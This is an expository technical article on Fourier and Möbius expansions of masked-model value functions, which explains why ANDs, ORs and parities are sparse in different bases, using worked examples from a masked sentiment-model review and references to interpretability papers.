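# Fourier and Möbius bases: which interactions each represents sparsely

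## What do Fourier and Möbius expansions say about a masked model?

The Fourier expansion and the Möbius expansion are two ways of writing a function of on/off switches as a weighted sum of simpler functions. Computer scientists have long used Fourier expansions to study circuits and voting rules, and game theorists have used Möbius expansions to study coalitions. Researchers use both to explain trained machine-learning models. They switch off parts of a model's input, record how the output changes, and expand the results to find out which parts act alone and which act together. Both expansions contain the same information but split it into terms differently, so an interaction that needs only one term in one expansion can need many in the other.

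### From a sentence to a function on masks

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) gave the film review "Her acting never fails to impress" to a version of the language model BERT fine-tuned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The model scored the full sentence at +0.98, strongly positive. With "never" masked, the score fell to −0.96. A separate score for each word cannot express the double negative in "never fails".

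A mask for an input with $n$ parts is a vector $m$ of $n$ zeros and ones, where $m_i = 1$ keeps part $i$ and $m_i = 0$ masks it. The review has six words, so it has $2^6 = 64$ masks, from all ones (the intact sentence) to all zeros. The value function $f$ maps each mask $m$ to the number $f(m)$ that the model outputs under it. For this same review, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the logit of the positive class, which is the model's raw score for "positive" before conversion to a probability. A model that writes text doesn't output a single such number, so *SPEX* instead uses the average log-probability per token of the model's original answer, given the masked prompt.

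Besides words, *SPEX* masks whole documents in a question-answering system and patches of an image. The definition also applies to components inside a model, such as attention heads, the units of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Each masked part is replaced by a baseline value, which may be a mask token, zero, an average, or a value from another run. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, take the baseline from a fixed reference input and note that the first such reference for images was a black picture. Changing the baseline changes $f$, and so in general the coefficients in either expansion. The function is also specific to one input, so a different review has its own outputs and coefficients.

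### Why $2^n$ outputs need $2^n$ building blocks

Once the input and the baseline are fixed, a value function is a list of $2^n$ numbers, one per mask, so it is a vector in a $2^n$-dimensional space. A basis of that space is a set of functions from which every value function $f$ can be built as a weighted sum in exactly one way. The weights are the coefficients of $f$ in that basis. Every basis contains exactly $2^n$ functions, because fewer could not represent every value function and more would make the weights non-unique.

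The most obvious basis has one indicator function per mask, equal to 1 on that mask and 0 on all others. The coefficients are then the outputs themselves, so this expansion explains nothing, but the Möbius expansion can be derived from it. The indicator of a given mask is a product with one factor per part, $m_i$ if the mask keeps part $i$ and $(1 - m_i)$ if it does not. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, multiply out these brackets and collect terms. This gives the Möbius expansion, a weighted sum of products of the $m_i$ with one product for each set of parts.

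*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2014) makes the same argument with switches that are +1 or −1. The switch $x_i = (-1)^{m_i}$ is −1 when the mask keeps part $i$ and +1 when it does not. Each factor of the indicator becomes $(1 - x_i)/2$ or $(1 + x_i)/2$, and multiplying out leaves products of the $x_i$. The product over a set $S$, called the parity function of $S$, is +1 if the mask keeps an even number of the parts in $S$ and −1 if it keeps an odd number. The weighted sum of parity functions is the Fourier expansion.

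There are $2^n$ subsets of $n$ parts, counting the empty one, so either procedure yields $2^n$ functions. Every $f$ can be built from these functions, and the space of all such $f$ has $2^n$ dimensions, so they form a basis. The outputs therefore determine the weights uniquely. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) sets this out for the Fourier case.

### The two pairs of formulas

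In the formulas below, $S$ and $T$ are sets of parts, $|S|$ is the number of parts in $S$, and $f(T)$ is short for the output under the mask that keeps exactly the parts in $T$. The Möbius expansion and its inverse are

$$f(m) = \sum_{S} a(S) \prod_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(T).$$

The product equals 1 when the mask keeps every part in $S$ and 0 otherwise, so it is a logical AND (for the empty set it is 1 by convention). The output under a mask is the sum of the coefficients of all the sets that the mask keeps whole. The inverse formula computes each coefficient by alternately adding and subtracting outputs. For a pair, the coefficient is the output with both parts kept, minus the two outputs with only one part kept, plus the output with neither.

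The Fourier expansion and its inverse are

$$f(m) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S)\, \chi_S(m), \qquad \hat f(S) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{m} f(m)\, \chi_S(m), \qquad \chi_S(m) = (-1)^{\sum_{i \in S} m_i}.$$

Here $\chi_S$ is the parity function of $S$. The coefficient is the average of the output times the parity, with all masks weighted equally. De Wolf (2008), in *A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube*, describes it as a measure of the correlation between $f$ and $\chi_S$. For the empty set the parity is always 1, so $\hat f(\emptyset)$ is the average output.

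The Fourier inverse is so simple because the parity functions are orthogonal, meaning the product of any two different ones averages to zero over all masks. The product $\chi_S \chi_T$ is itself a parity function, over the parts that lie in exactly one of the two sets. When $S$ and $T$ differ, there is at least one such part, and switching it on or off flips the sign, so half of all masks give +1 and the other half −1. Multiplying the expansion by $\chi_S$ and averaging over masks therefore leaves only $\hat f(S)$. ANDs are not orthogonal, because the product of the AND over $S$ and the AND over $T$ is the AND over both sets together, which is never negative and equals 1 on at least one mask, so its average is positive. Grabisch and Labreuche count this as a drawback of the AND basis.

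### A model with two maskable words

Suppose only "never" and "fails" can be masked, and the other four words always stay. Let $m_1$ be the switch for "never" and $m_2$ the switch for "fails". The outputs here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| $m_1$ (never) | $m_2$ (fails) | Input to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Her acting ___ ___ to impress | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | Her acting never ___ to impress | −1 |
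| 0 | 1 | Her acting ___ fails to impress | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | Her acting never fails to impress | 6 |

Writing $f$ with the four indicators and multiplying out gives the Möbius expansion directly:

$$2(1-m_1)(1-m_2) - m_1(1-m_2) - 3(1-m_1)m_2 + 6m_1m_2 = 2 - 3m_1 - 5m_2 + 12m_1m_2.$$

Each Fourier coefficient is the average of the four outputs after each is multiplied by the parity function's sign. For "never", the two outputs with the word masked are added and the two with it kept are subtracted, so the coefficient is $(2 - 3 + 1 - 6)/4 = -1.5$. For the pair, the outputs with both words kept or both masked are added and the other two are subtracted, so the coefficient is $(2 + 6 + 1 + 3)/4 = 3$.

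| Set | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 2 | 1 |
| never | −3 | −1.5 |
| fails | −5 | −0.5 |
| never, fails | 12 | 3 |

The Möbius column starts from the fully masked input. With both words masked, the output is 2. Restoring "never" alone lowers it by 3, and restoring "fails" alone lowers it by 5. If the two effects were additive, the output for the full sentence would be −6. It is actually 6, so the pair's coefficient is 12, which is what the pair adds beyond its subsets when all else is masked.

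The Fourier column consists of averages. The mean of the four outputs is 1. For a single word, the parity function is −1 when the word is present, so a negative coefficient means that keeping the word *raises* the output on average. The outputs average 2.5 with "never" kept and −0.5 with it masked, and the coefficient is minus half the difference, or −1.5. For "fails" the two averages are 1.5 and 0.5, so the coefficient is −0.5. For the pair, masks that keep both words or neither average 4, masks that keep just one average −2, and the coefficient is half the difference, or 3.

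"Never" lowers the score by 3 in the Möbius column and raises it by 3 in the Fourier column. Both are correct, because the Möbius coefficient is the effect of "never" when "fails" is masked, while the Fourier coefficient averages that effect with the effect when "fails" is present. The real review shows a similar difference. *Learning to Understand* reports strongly negative Möbius coefficients for "never" and for "fails", and a strongly positive one for the two together. *SPEX* reports that methods that give each word a single score rate both words as positive.

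With more parts, the two kinds of coefficient depend on very different numbers of outputs. If all six words of the review can be masked, the Möbius coefficient of "never" and "fails" depends only on the four outputs in which the other four words are masked. The Fourier coefficient of the same pair depends on all 64 outputs.

### Order, degree and a short list

The order of a coefficient is the number of parts in its set: "never" has order 1, the pair has order 2. The degree of $f$ is the highest order at which it has a nonzero coefficient. This definition does not have to name a basis, because the degree is the same in both. The reason lies in the conversion formulas, which Grabisch and Labreuche derive by substituting one expansion into the other:

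$$\hat f(S) = (-1)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{a(T)}{2^{|T|}}, \qquad a(S) = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} \hat f(T).$$

Both sums run only over $S$ and the sets that contain it, so the Möbius coefficients above a given order are all zero exactly when the Fourier coefficients above that order are all zero. In the example, the Möbius coefficient of "never", calculated from the Fourier column, is $-2 \times (-1.5 + 3) = -3$.

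The two transforms come from different fields. According to O'Donnell, the Fourier expansion dates to 1923, when Walsh introduced an orthonormal family of functions with values +1 and −1 to compare with sines and cosines. Engineers and mathematicians classifying switching circuits arrived at the same coefficients in the 1950s, and in 1959 Golomb was the first to recognise the link to Walsh's series. The coefficients are also called Walsh–Hadamard coefficients, with Hadamard's name included because a table of all the parity functions, with a row for each set and a column for each mask, is a Hadamard matrix, which is a square array of +1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal.

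Rota brought the Möbius transform into combinatorics in 1964. It generalises inclusion–exclusion, the rule for counting the members of overlapping sets without counting anyone twice (*Dressed coherent states in finite quantum systems*, 2017). Game theorists already had the Möbius coefficients under another name, Harsanyi dividends. In their setting, the parts are players, a mask is a coalition, and $f$ is what the coalition can earn. In 1959, Harsanyi assigned each coalition a dividend to be divided among its members, building on a decomposition that Shapley had used to prove the uniqueness of the Shapley value, a rule for sharing joint earnings (Dehez, *On Harsanyi dividends and asymmetric values*, 2017).

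Neither transform shortens the description of a model by itself, because each turns $2^n$ outputs into $2^n$ coefficients. Fast algorithms for both take on the order of $n2^n$ steps, about 20 million for 20 parts. Running the model under every mask is much harder, and for a prompt of 8,000 words it is infeasible. *Learning to Understand*, by Kang and colleagues, notes that nobody could interpret $2^{8000}$ coefficients even if they could be computed. But many of the coefficients they computed for the film review were insignificant, so a short list of large ones may be enough to describe a model's behaviour.

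A function is sparse in a basis if few of its coefficients are nonzero, and approximately sparse if a few coefficients reproduce it closely. Low degree also limits how many coefficients can be nonzero. With 20 parts there are 1,048,576 coefficients, but only 211 of order 2 or less. A sparse function can still have high degree, since a single term over all 20 parts has degree 20. A function has the same degree in both bases, but its sparsity can differ. An AND of $k$ parts has one nonzero Möbius coefficient and $2^k$ nonzero Fourier coefficients, and the counts are reversed for a parity of $k$ parts.

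## Why is an AND one Möbius term but 2^k Fourier coefficients, and parity the reverse?

Both counts come from rewriting one switch. The parity function of a single part, written $\chi_i$, is −1 when the mask keeps part $i$ and +1 when it does not. Each kind of switch is therefore a sum of two terms in the other coding:

$$m_i = \frac{1-\chi_i}{2}, \qquad \chi_i = 1 - 2m_i.$$

An AND of $k$ inputs is a product of $k$ variables with values 0 and 1, which is one Möbius term, while a parity is a product of $k$ variables with values 1 and −1, which is one Fourier term. Writing either product in the other basis replaces each variable with a two-term sum, and multiplying out the $k$ sums gives $2^k$ terms.

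### Multiplying out the products

For two parts, the AND becomes

$$m_1m_2 = \frac{(1-\chi_1)(1-\chi_2)}{4} = \tfrac14 - \tfrac14\chi_1 - \tfrac14\chi_2 + \tfrac14\chi_1\chi_2,$$

and the parity becomes

$$\chi_1\chi_2 = (1-2m_1)(1-2m_2) = 1 - 2m_1 - 2m_2 + 4m_1m_2.$$

Substituting the four masks confirms both results.

| $m_1$ | $m_2$ | AND as a sum of parities | Parity as a sum of ANDs |
|---|---|---|---|
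| 0 | 0 | ¼ − ¼ − ¼ + ¼ = 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ¼ + ¼ − ¼ − ¼ = 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| 0 | 1 | ¼ − ¼ + ¼ − ¼ = 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| 1 | 1 | ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 1 | 1 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 1 |

For a set $S$ of $k$ parts, each term of the multiplied-out product comes from choosing one of the two entries in every bracket. The parts whose switch is chosen form a subset $T$ of $S$, so there is one term per subset:

$$\prod_{i \in S} m_i = \frac{1}{2^k} \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|T|} \chi_T, \qquad \chi_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-2)^{|T|} \prod_{i \in T} m_i.$$

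Different choices give different subsets, so no two terms combine, and every coefficient is nonzero. A function has only one expansion in each basis, so neither sum can be shortened. An AND of ten parts has 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/1,024. A parity of ten parts has 1,024 nonzero Möbius coefficients, whose sizes range from 1 for the empty set to 1,024 for the full set.

The signs in the first formula depend on which value represents a switch that is on. *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (Filmus, 2025) uses +1, which makes all $2^k$ Fourier coefficients of the AND positive without changing their number or size.

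Parity also has a more familiar version, the exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when the mask keeps an odd number of the parts in $S$ and 0 otherwise. It equals $(1-\chi_S)/2$, so it has two Fourier coefficients: ½ for the empty set and −½ for $S$. In the Möbius basis, the constant terms cancel and the rest remain:

$$\frac{1-\chi_S}{2} = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} (-2)^{|T|-1} \prod_{i \in T} m_i.$$

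Parity with outputs 0 and 1 has $2^k - 1$ Möbius terms. For two parts, it is $m_1 + m_2 - 2m_1m_2$. Switching the outputs between 0 and 1 and +1 and −1 multiplies $f$ by a nonzero number and adds a constant, so in either basis it can create or remove only the coefficient of the empty set. The contrast between AND and parity therefore holds for both choices of output labels.

### What happens when one part flips

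Flipping any part in $S$ reverses the sign of the parity, whichever other parts the mask keeps. Flipping a part changes the AND only if the mask keeps all the other $k-1$ parts. O'Donnell calls a part pivotal for a mask if flipping that part changes the output, and defines the part's influence as the fraction of masks for which it is pivotal. Each part has influence 1 in a parity and $2^{1-k}$ in an AND of $k$ parts, which is 1/512 for ten parts.

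A parity is +1 or −1 on every mask, so a weighted sum of parities can equal an AND only if they cancel wherever the AND is 0. When the mask keeps all of $S$, the factor $(-1)^{|T|}$ and the parity $\chi_T$ have the same sign for every subset $T$, so the $2^k$ terms, each equal to $2^{-k}$, add up to 1. When the mask drops some part $j$ of $S$, each subset without $j$ can be paired with the same subset plus $j$. Adding $j$ reverses the sign of $(-1)^{|T|}$ but leaves the parity unchanged, so each pair cancels. Leaving out any one parity would cause an error of size $2^{-k}$ on every mask.

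Exactly half of all rules with outputs 0 and 1 on a given set of parts output 1 on an odd number of masks. These rules have no zero Fourier coefficients, a result O'Donnell (2021) sets as an exercise. A Fourier coefficient is the average of the output times a parity. For a rule with outputs 0 and 1, this is a sum of +1s and −1s, one for each mask where the output is 1, divided by the total number of masks. If the number of +1s and −1s is odd, their sum is odd and cannot be zero. An AND over all the parts outputs 1 on one mask, and an OR on all masks but one, so both are examples.

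Writing a parity as a sum of ANDs takes a term for every subset of its parts. The AND over $T$ equals 1 once a mask keeps every part in $T$, and it stays at 1 however many more parts the mask keeps, whereas the parity changes sign with each additional part. With no parts kept, the parity is 1, so the constant term is 1. Keeping one part must bring the total to −1, so each single part needs a coefficient of −2. With two parts kept, the terms so far add up to 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, but the parity is 1, so each pair needs +4. With three parts kept, the terms so far add up to 1 − 6 + 12 = 7, but the parity is −1, so each triple needs −8. The coefficients keep doubling in size and alternating in sign, because the terms at each order must correct the total from the lower orders.

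When the mask changes at random, an AND stays a single term if the changes only remove parts, and a parity does if they switch parts on and off with equal probability. Suppose that each kept part survives with probability $\lambda$ and is otherwise masked. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* proves that an AND of $k$ parts becomes, on average, $\lambda^k$ times itself, since all $k$ parts must survive. A parity of $k$ parts becomes a mixture of the $2^k$ parities over its subsets. Now suppose that each switch flips, in either direction, with probability $(1-\rho)/2$. Filmus shows that a parity of $k$ parts then becomes $\rho^k$ times itself. An AND spreads over $2^k$ terms under these flips.

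### Converting a whole function

We can convert a function with several terms by converting each term and adding the results. An AND over $T$ with coefficient $a(T)$ contributes $(-1)^{|S|}a(T)/2^{|T|}$ to the Fourier coefficient of every subset $S$ of $T$. A parity over $T$ with coefficient $\hat f(T)$ contributes $(-2)^{|S|}\hat f(T)$ to the Möbius coefficient of every such $S$. Adding the contributions to one set $S$ gives the two conversion formulas from the previous section. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) derives them this way.

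Contributions from different terms can cancel. Take an invented model in which two words together lower the score by 4 if a third word is masked and raise it by 4 if the third word is present. Its Möbius expansion has two terms, $-4m_1m_2 + 8m_1m_2m_3$. The first contributes to four Fourier coefficients and the second to eight:

| Set | From $-4m_1m_2$ | From $8m_1m_2m_3$ | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
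| empty | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Only four Fourier coefficients are nonzero, although an AND of three parts has eight when it stands alone.

Contributions go only from a set to its subsets, so $f$ has the same degree in both bases. If no larger set containing $S$ has a nonzero coefficient, $S$ receives only its own contribution, and $a(S) = (-2)^{|S|}\hat f(S)$. The highest-order interactions therefore involve the same sets in both bases, and their coefficients differ only by a known factor. The bases can differ in which sets have nonzero coefficients only among proper subsets of the maximal sets with nonzero coefficients. In the table, the triple has a Möbius coefficient of 8 and a Fourier coefficient of −1, and the factor is $(-2)^3 = -8$.

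For a rule whose outputs are only +1 and −1, low degree alone guarantees a short Fourier expansion. With the outputs recoded as 0 and 1, the Möbius coefficients are whole numbers, because the formula for them only adds and subtracts outputs. Converting to Fourier divides them by at most $2^d$, where $d$ is the degree. Returning to outputs of +1 and −1 doubles the result, so every Fourier coefficient is a whole multiple of $2^{1-d}$ (also an exercise in O'Donnell). Their squares add up to the average of $f^2$, which is 1 here, so at most $4^{d-1}$ coefficients can be nonzero, or four for degree 2, however many parts the model has. This limit does not apply to a logit, which can take any value.

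### How large the gap can be

Suppose $f$ has $s$ nonzero terms in one basis, each of order at most $d$. Each term contributes to at most $2^d$ coefficients in the other basis, so $f$ has at most $s \cdot 2^d$ nonzero terms there. The same bound applies to the conversion back, so $f$ must also have at least $s/2^d$ nonzero terms in the other basis.

| Highest order $d$ | Most terms from one term | Most terms from ten terms |
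|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 31 |
| 3 | 8 | 71 |
| 5 | 32 | 311 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,231 |

The last column is for ten terms with no parts in common. It is slightly below $10 \cdot 2^d$ because all ten terms contribute to the same empty set. When terms overlap, they share more subsets and the gap between the two bases shrinks. For example, the simple bound for 100 pairwise ANDs among 20 parts is 400 Fourier coefficients, but there are at most 121, one for each of the 100 pairs, one for each of the 20 single parts and one for the empty set. The choice of basis therefore has little effect on the length of the list for a model with many pairwise interactions and nothing higher. It matters most when there are a few interactions of high order.

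The number of terms also affects how many model runs it takes to find them. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, note that most standard learning methods take time proportional to $2^d$ on functions made of ANDs, because they rely on the Fourier expansion. Their own algorithm searches for the Möbius terms directly. Masking a group of parts removes from the output exactly the terms that contain a part from that group. If the output changes, at least one such term exists, and the algorithm divides the group further until it has identified each set. The number of model runs grows in proportion to $s\,d\log(n/d)$, with no factor of $2^d$. The guarantee requires exact outputs and coefficients that don't cancel when added in groups, because the algorithm would discard a group of terms that summed to zero.

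### Why a full fit is the same in both bases

Researchers often fit a limited number of terms to a sample of outputs instead of computing every coefficient. If they include all terms up to some order $k$, the two bases can represent exactly the same functions, because each parity of order at most $k$ is a weighted sum of ANDs of order at most $k$, and vice versa. Fumagalli and colleagues state this as a lemma and credit it to earlier work by Grabisch and by Zhou and colleagues. An unpenalised least-squares fit therefore gives the same predictions in both bases, provided that the sampled masks determine a unique best fit. With too few masks, many functions fit equally well, and the choice among them can depend on the basis.

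The two-word model from the previous section makes this concrete. Its outputs were 2, −1, −3 and 6, for neither word kept, only "never", only "fails", and both. The best fit of order 1, with all four masks weighted equally, is

$$1 - 1.5\chi_1 - 0.5\chi_2 = -1 + 3m_1 + m_2.$$

The left side is a sum of parities and the right side is a sum of ANDs, but both predict −1, 2, 0 and 3 for the four masks, with a mean squared error of 9.

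The coefficients on the left are the Fourier coefficients of the original model, because parities are orthogonal and leaving out the pair does not change the best values for the others. The coefficients on the right are not the model's Möbius coefficients, which were 2, −3 and −5. Deleting the pair from the Möbius expansion gives $2 - 3m_1 - 5m_2$, which is exact on three masks but predicts −6 instead of 6 for the full sentence, for a mean squared error of 36. When a fitted sum of ANDs omits higher orders, its coefficients are therefore different quantities from the Möbius coefficients. For "never", the two have opposite signs, +3 and −3.

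The equality holds for any list of sets that includes every subset of each set on it, because the conversion needs only those subsets. It fails if any of them is missing. For example, a constant plus the AND of two parts can single out the mask that keeps both, but a constant plus their parity can only separate masks that keep exactly one part from masks that keep both or neither.

A method that looks for a short list will usually produce gaps, and it can then select different terms in each basis. Suppose that a fit to the two-word model may use a constant and only two other terms. Trying every combination gives these best fits:

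| | Parities | ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit | $1 - 1.5\chi_1 + 3\chi_1\chi_2$ | $0.5 - 3.5m_2 + 9m_1m_2$ |
| Terms selected | "never" and the pair | "fails" and the pair |
| Predictions (neither, "never", "fails", both) | 2.5, −0.5, −3.5, 5.5 | 0.5, 0.5, −3, 6 |
| Mean squared error | 0.25 | 1.125 |

Both fits include the pair, but they differ in which word also matters on its own. If a third term is allowed, both fits reproduce all four outputs exactly, so their predictions are the same.

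Many sparse methods, such as the lasso, penalise the sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients rather than the number of terms. An AND of $k$ parts has one Möbius coefficient of 1 and $2^k$ Fourier coefficients of size $2^{-k}$, so the sum is 1 in both bases. For a parity of $k$ parts, the sum is 1 in the Fourier basis but $3^k$ in the Möbius basis, or 59,049 for ten parts. These methods therefore penalise a parity heavily when it is written in ANDs, but penalise an AND equally in either basis.

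ANDs are also harder than parities to distinguish using data. The cosine between two functions over all masks measures how similar they are. It is 0 if they are orthogonal and 1 if they are equal up to a positive factor. Any two different parities have a cosine of 0. An AND and the same AND with one more part have a cosine of about 0.71, however many parts the first AND has, so a fit can easily use one in place of the other. Erginbas and colleagues cite this overlap as the reason standard sparse-recovery methods do not work in the AND basis.

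Fumagalli and colleagues use both the equality for full lists and the difference for short ones to estimate Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its parts. They prove that these values depend only on the odd component of $f$, the portion that changes sign when every kept part is masked and every masked part is kept. This exchange changes the sign of only the odd-order parities, so a method that fits parities can drop the even-order ones. An AND of one or more parts is neither odd nor even, so no such rule exists for individual ANDs.

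When the fit includes every term up to order $k$, ANDs and parities can represent the same functions, so the ANDs can still represent the odd and even components separately. The researchers use this to prove that if $k$ is odd and the sample contains each mask together with its opposite, adding all the terms of order $k+1$ leaves the estimated Shapley values unchanged. When the fit includes only a short list of terms, they select parities of odd order instead. In tests with 10,000 sampled masks, a list of roughly 1,000 terms reduced the squared error of the Shapley values at least sixfold compared with a fit without interactions.

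## How does the encoding of masks change which interactions look simple?

An AND of $k$ parts has a single Möbius term because the masks code a kept part as 1 and a masked part as 0. If the coding were reversed, the model would still run on the same inputs and give the same outputs, but the AND would have $2^k$ terms. Changing the baseline value, unlike reversing the coding, can change $f$ itself.

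### Exchanging kept and masked

The exchange changes the sign of odd-order parities only, which is the fact that Fumagalli and colleagues used to estimate Shapley values. With $g(m) = f(1-m)$ for the exchanged value function,

$$\hat g(S) = (-1)^{|S|}\hat f(S).$$

Every Fourier coefficient has the same size under either coding, so the same sets have nonzero coefficients. The sizes also stay the same if the researcher recodes only some of the parts, but a coefficient changes sign when its set contains an odd number of recoded parts. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues use this by running the model on masks with chosen positions flipped, then identifying the set for each large coefficient from its pattern of sign changes.

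In the Möbius basis, the exchange replaces each $m_i$ with $1-m_i$. The new building block for $S$ equals 1 when the mask removes every part in $S$. This is the flipped Möbius basis, and with $N$ for the set of all parts, its expansion and inverse are

$$f(m) = \sum_S b(S) \prod_{i \in S}(1-m_i), \qquad b(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(N \setminus T).$$

The ordinary coefficient $a(S)$ uses outputs with everything outside $S$ masked, while $b(S)$ uses outputs with everything outside $S$ kept. The invented model with two maskable words, "never" and "fails", becomes

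$$6 - 9(1-m_1) - 7(1-m_2) + 12(1-m_1)(1-m_2).$$

This expansion starts from the full sentence, which scores 6. Removing "never" lowers the score by 9, and removing "fails" lowers it by 7. In the ordinary expansion, *adding* "never" lowered the score by 3.

An OR shows how much the exchange can matter. It equals 1 if the mask keeps at least one part in $S$, so it is 0 only when the mask removes them all:

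$$\text{OR}_S(m) = 1 - \prod_{i \in S}(1-m_i) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|T|+1} \prod_{i \in T} m_i.$$

An OR of $k$ parts, $1-\prod_{i=1}^k(1-m_i)$, has two terms in the flipped basis. Multiplying it out gives $2^k-1$ ordinary Möbius terms. For two parts these are $m_1 + m_2 - m_1m_2$, and for ten parts there are 1,023 of them.

| Function of $k$ parts | Möbius terms | Flipped Möbius terms | Fourier terms |
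|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | $2^k$ | $2^k$ |
| OR | $2^k-1$ | 2 | $2^k$ |
| Parity | $2^k$ | $2^k$ | 1 |

The coding can also differ from part to part. A rule that equals 1 only when the mask keeps part 1 and removes part 2 is $m_1(1-m_2) = m_1 - m_1m_2$. It has two Möbius terms, but only one if the researcher recodes part 2 alone so that 1 means removed. With $n$ parts there are $2^n$ such codings, each with its own list of AND terms, but the same Fourier terms are nonzero in all of them.

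Researchers who explain neural networks with AND and OR interactions rely on the exchange. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, split the output into a component $v_{\text{and}}$, which they expand in ANDs, and a component $v_{\text{or}}$, which they expand in ORs. (Choosing the split is a fitting problem of its own.) Their coefficient for an OR over $S$ is

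$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_{\text{or}}(N \setminus T),$$

which is minus the flipped Möbius coefficient of $v_{\text{or}}$. The minus sign comes from the one in front of the product in the OR formula. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, prove the correspondence by treating the masked sentence as the input and the original words as the masked state. An OR interaction then turns into an AND interaction with the opposite sign. Their example of an AND is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner that needs both words. Their example of an OR is a review that calls the service "terrible" and the food "awful", where either word is enough to make the review negative.

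Writing an effect as an OR rather than as several ANDs can change the conclusion. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) tests language models on legal cases in which experts have marked some phrases as relevant to the verdict and others as forbidden, for instance because they describe what another person did. An AND that contains a forbidden phrase counts as entirely unreliable, whereas the effect of an OR is split equally among its phrases. Suppose a score rises by 1 if the case contains one relevant phrase, one forbidden phrase, or both. As an OR, this effect is half reliable. As ANDs, it is +1 for the relevant phrase, +1 for the forbidden phrase and −1 for the pair, so only a third of the total absolute effect is reliable. The paper's fitting procedure minimizes the total absolute effect, so it would select the OR here.

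### A family of expansions from one end to the other

The two Möbius expansions belong to a continuous family that also contains the Fourier expansion. Choose a number $p$ from 0 to 1 and build everything from products of $(m_i - p)$. Since $m_i = p + (m_i - p)$, an AND over a set $A$ of $k$ parts is

$$\prod_{i \in A} m_i = \sum_{S \subseteq A} p^{\,k-|S|} \prod_{i \in S}(m_i - p).$$

At $p = 0$, only the full set has a nonzero coefficient, because its exponent is 0, and this is the single Möbius term. At $p = 1$, all $2^k$ coefficients equal 1, and the building blocks are products of $(m_i - 1)$, which are the flipped Möbius products with the sign reversed for sets of odd size. At $p = 1/2$, each factor is $m_i - \tfrac12 = -\tfrac12\chi_i$, so the building block for $S$ is the parity of $S$ multiplied by $(-\tfrac12)^{|S|}$. Multiplying $(-\tfrac12)^{|S|}$ by the coefficient of $S$ gives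 $(-1)^{|S|}2^{-k}$, the Fourier coefficient of an AND.

The same substitution works for ORs and parities:

| Function of $k$ parts | Coefficient of a nonempty subset $S$ | Value of $p$ that gives a short expansion |
|---|---|---|
| AND | $p^{\,k-\lvert S\rvert}$ | 0 |
| Parity | $(-2)^{\lvert S\rvert}(1-2p)^{k-\lvert S\rvert}$ | 1/2 |
| OR | $(-1)^{\lvert S\rvert+1}(1-p)^{k-\lvert S\rvert}$ | 1 |

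At every other $p$ between 0 and 1, each function has a nonzero coefficient on every nonempty subset.

For a general $f$, adding up the contributions of its Möbius terms gives

$$c_p(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} a(T)\, p^{|T|-|S|}.$$

This coefficient, $c_p(S)$, is the average interaction within $S$ over all contexts, where a context is a fixed state of every part outside $S$. The interaction in each context is the alternating sum of the outputs over the possible states of the parts in $S$. The mask keeps each outside part independently with probability $p$, so at $p = 0$ they are all masked, at $p = 1$ they are all present, and at $p = 1/2$ every context has equal weight.

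In the two-word model, the coefficient of "never" is $-3 + 12p$ and that of "fails" is $-5 + 12p$:

| Set | $p=0$ | $p=1/4$ | $p=1/2$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 6 |
| never | −3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| fails | −5 | −2 | 1 | 7 |
| never, fails | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

At $p = 1/4$, the coefficient for "never" alone is zero, so the word appears to matter only in combination with "fails". Its effect is −3 without "fails" and 9 with it, and these average to zero when the mask keeps "fails" a quarter of the time. The pair's coefficient is the same at every $p$ because no larger set contains the pair.

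Mathematicians know this family as $p$-biased Fourier analysis. *A Lower Bound for the Fourier Entropy of Boolean Functions* (2025) scales the building block of each part to

$$\frac{m_i - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

which has mean 0 and mean square 1 when masks keep each part with probability $p$. Under such masks, products over different sets are orthogonal, just as parities are under uniform masks. The ordinary Fourier expansion is the case $p = 1/2$, as *Boolean Functions with Biased Inputs* (2019) notes. A researcher whose masks keep 90% of the words can use $p = 0.9$ and retain the useful property that leaving out one term does not change the best values for the rest. The scaling breaks down at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, where the denominator is zero. All the probability then falls on a single mask, and on that mask every building block except the constant is zero. Without the scaling, the products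 still form a basis, but not an orthogonal one.

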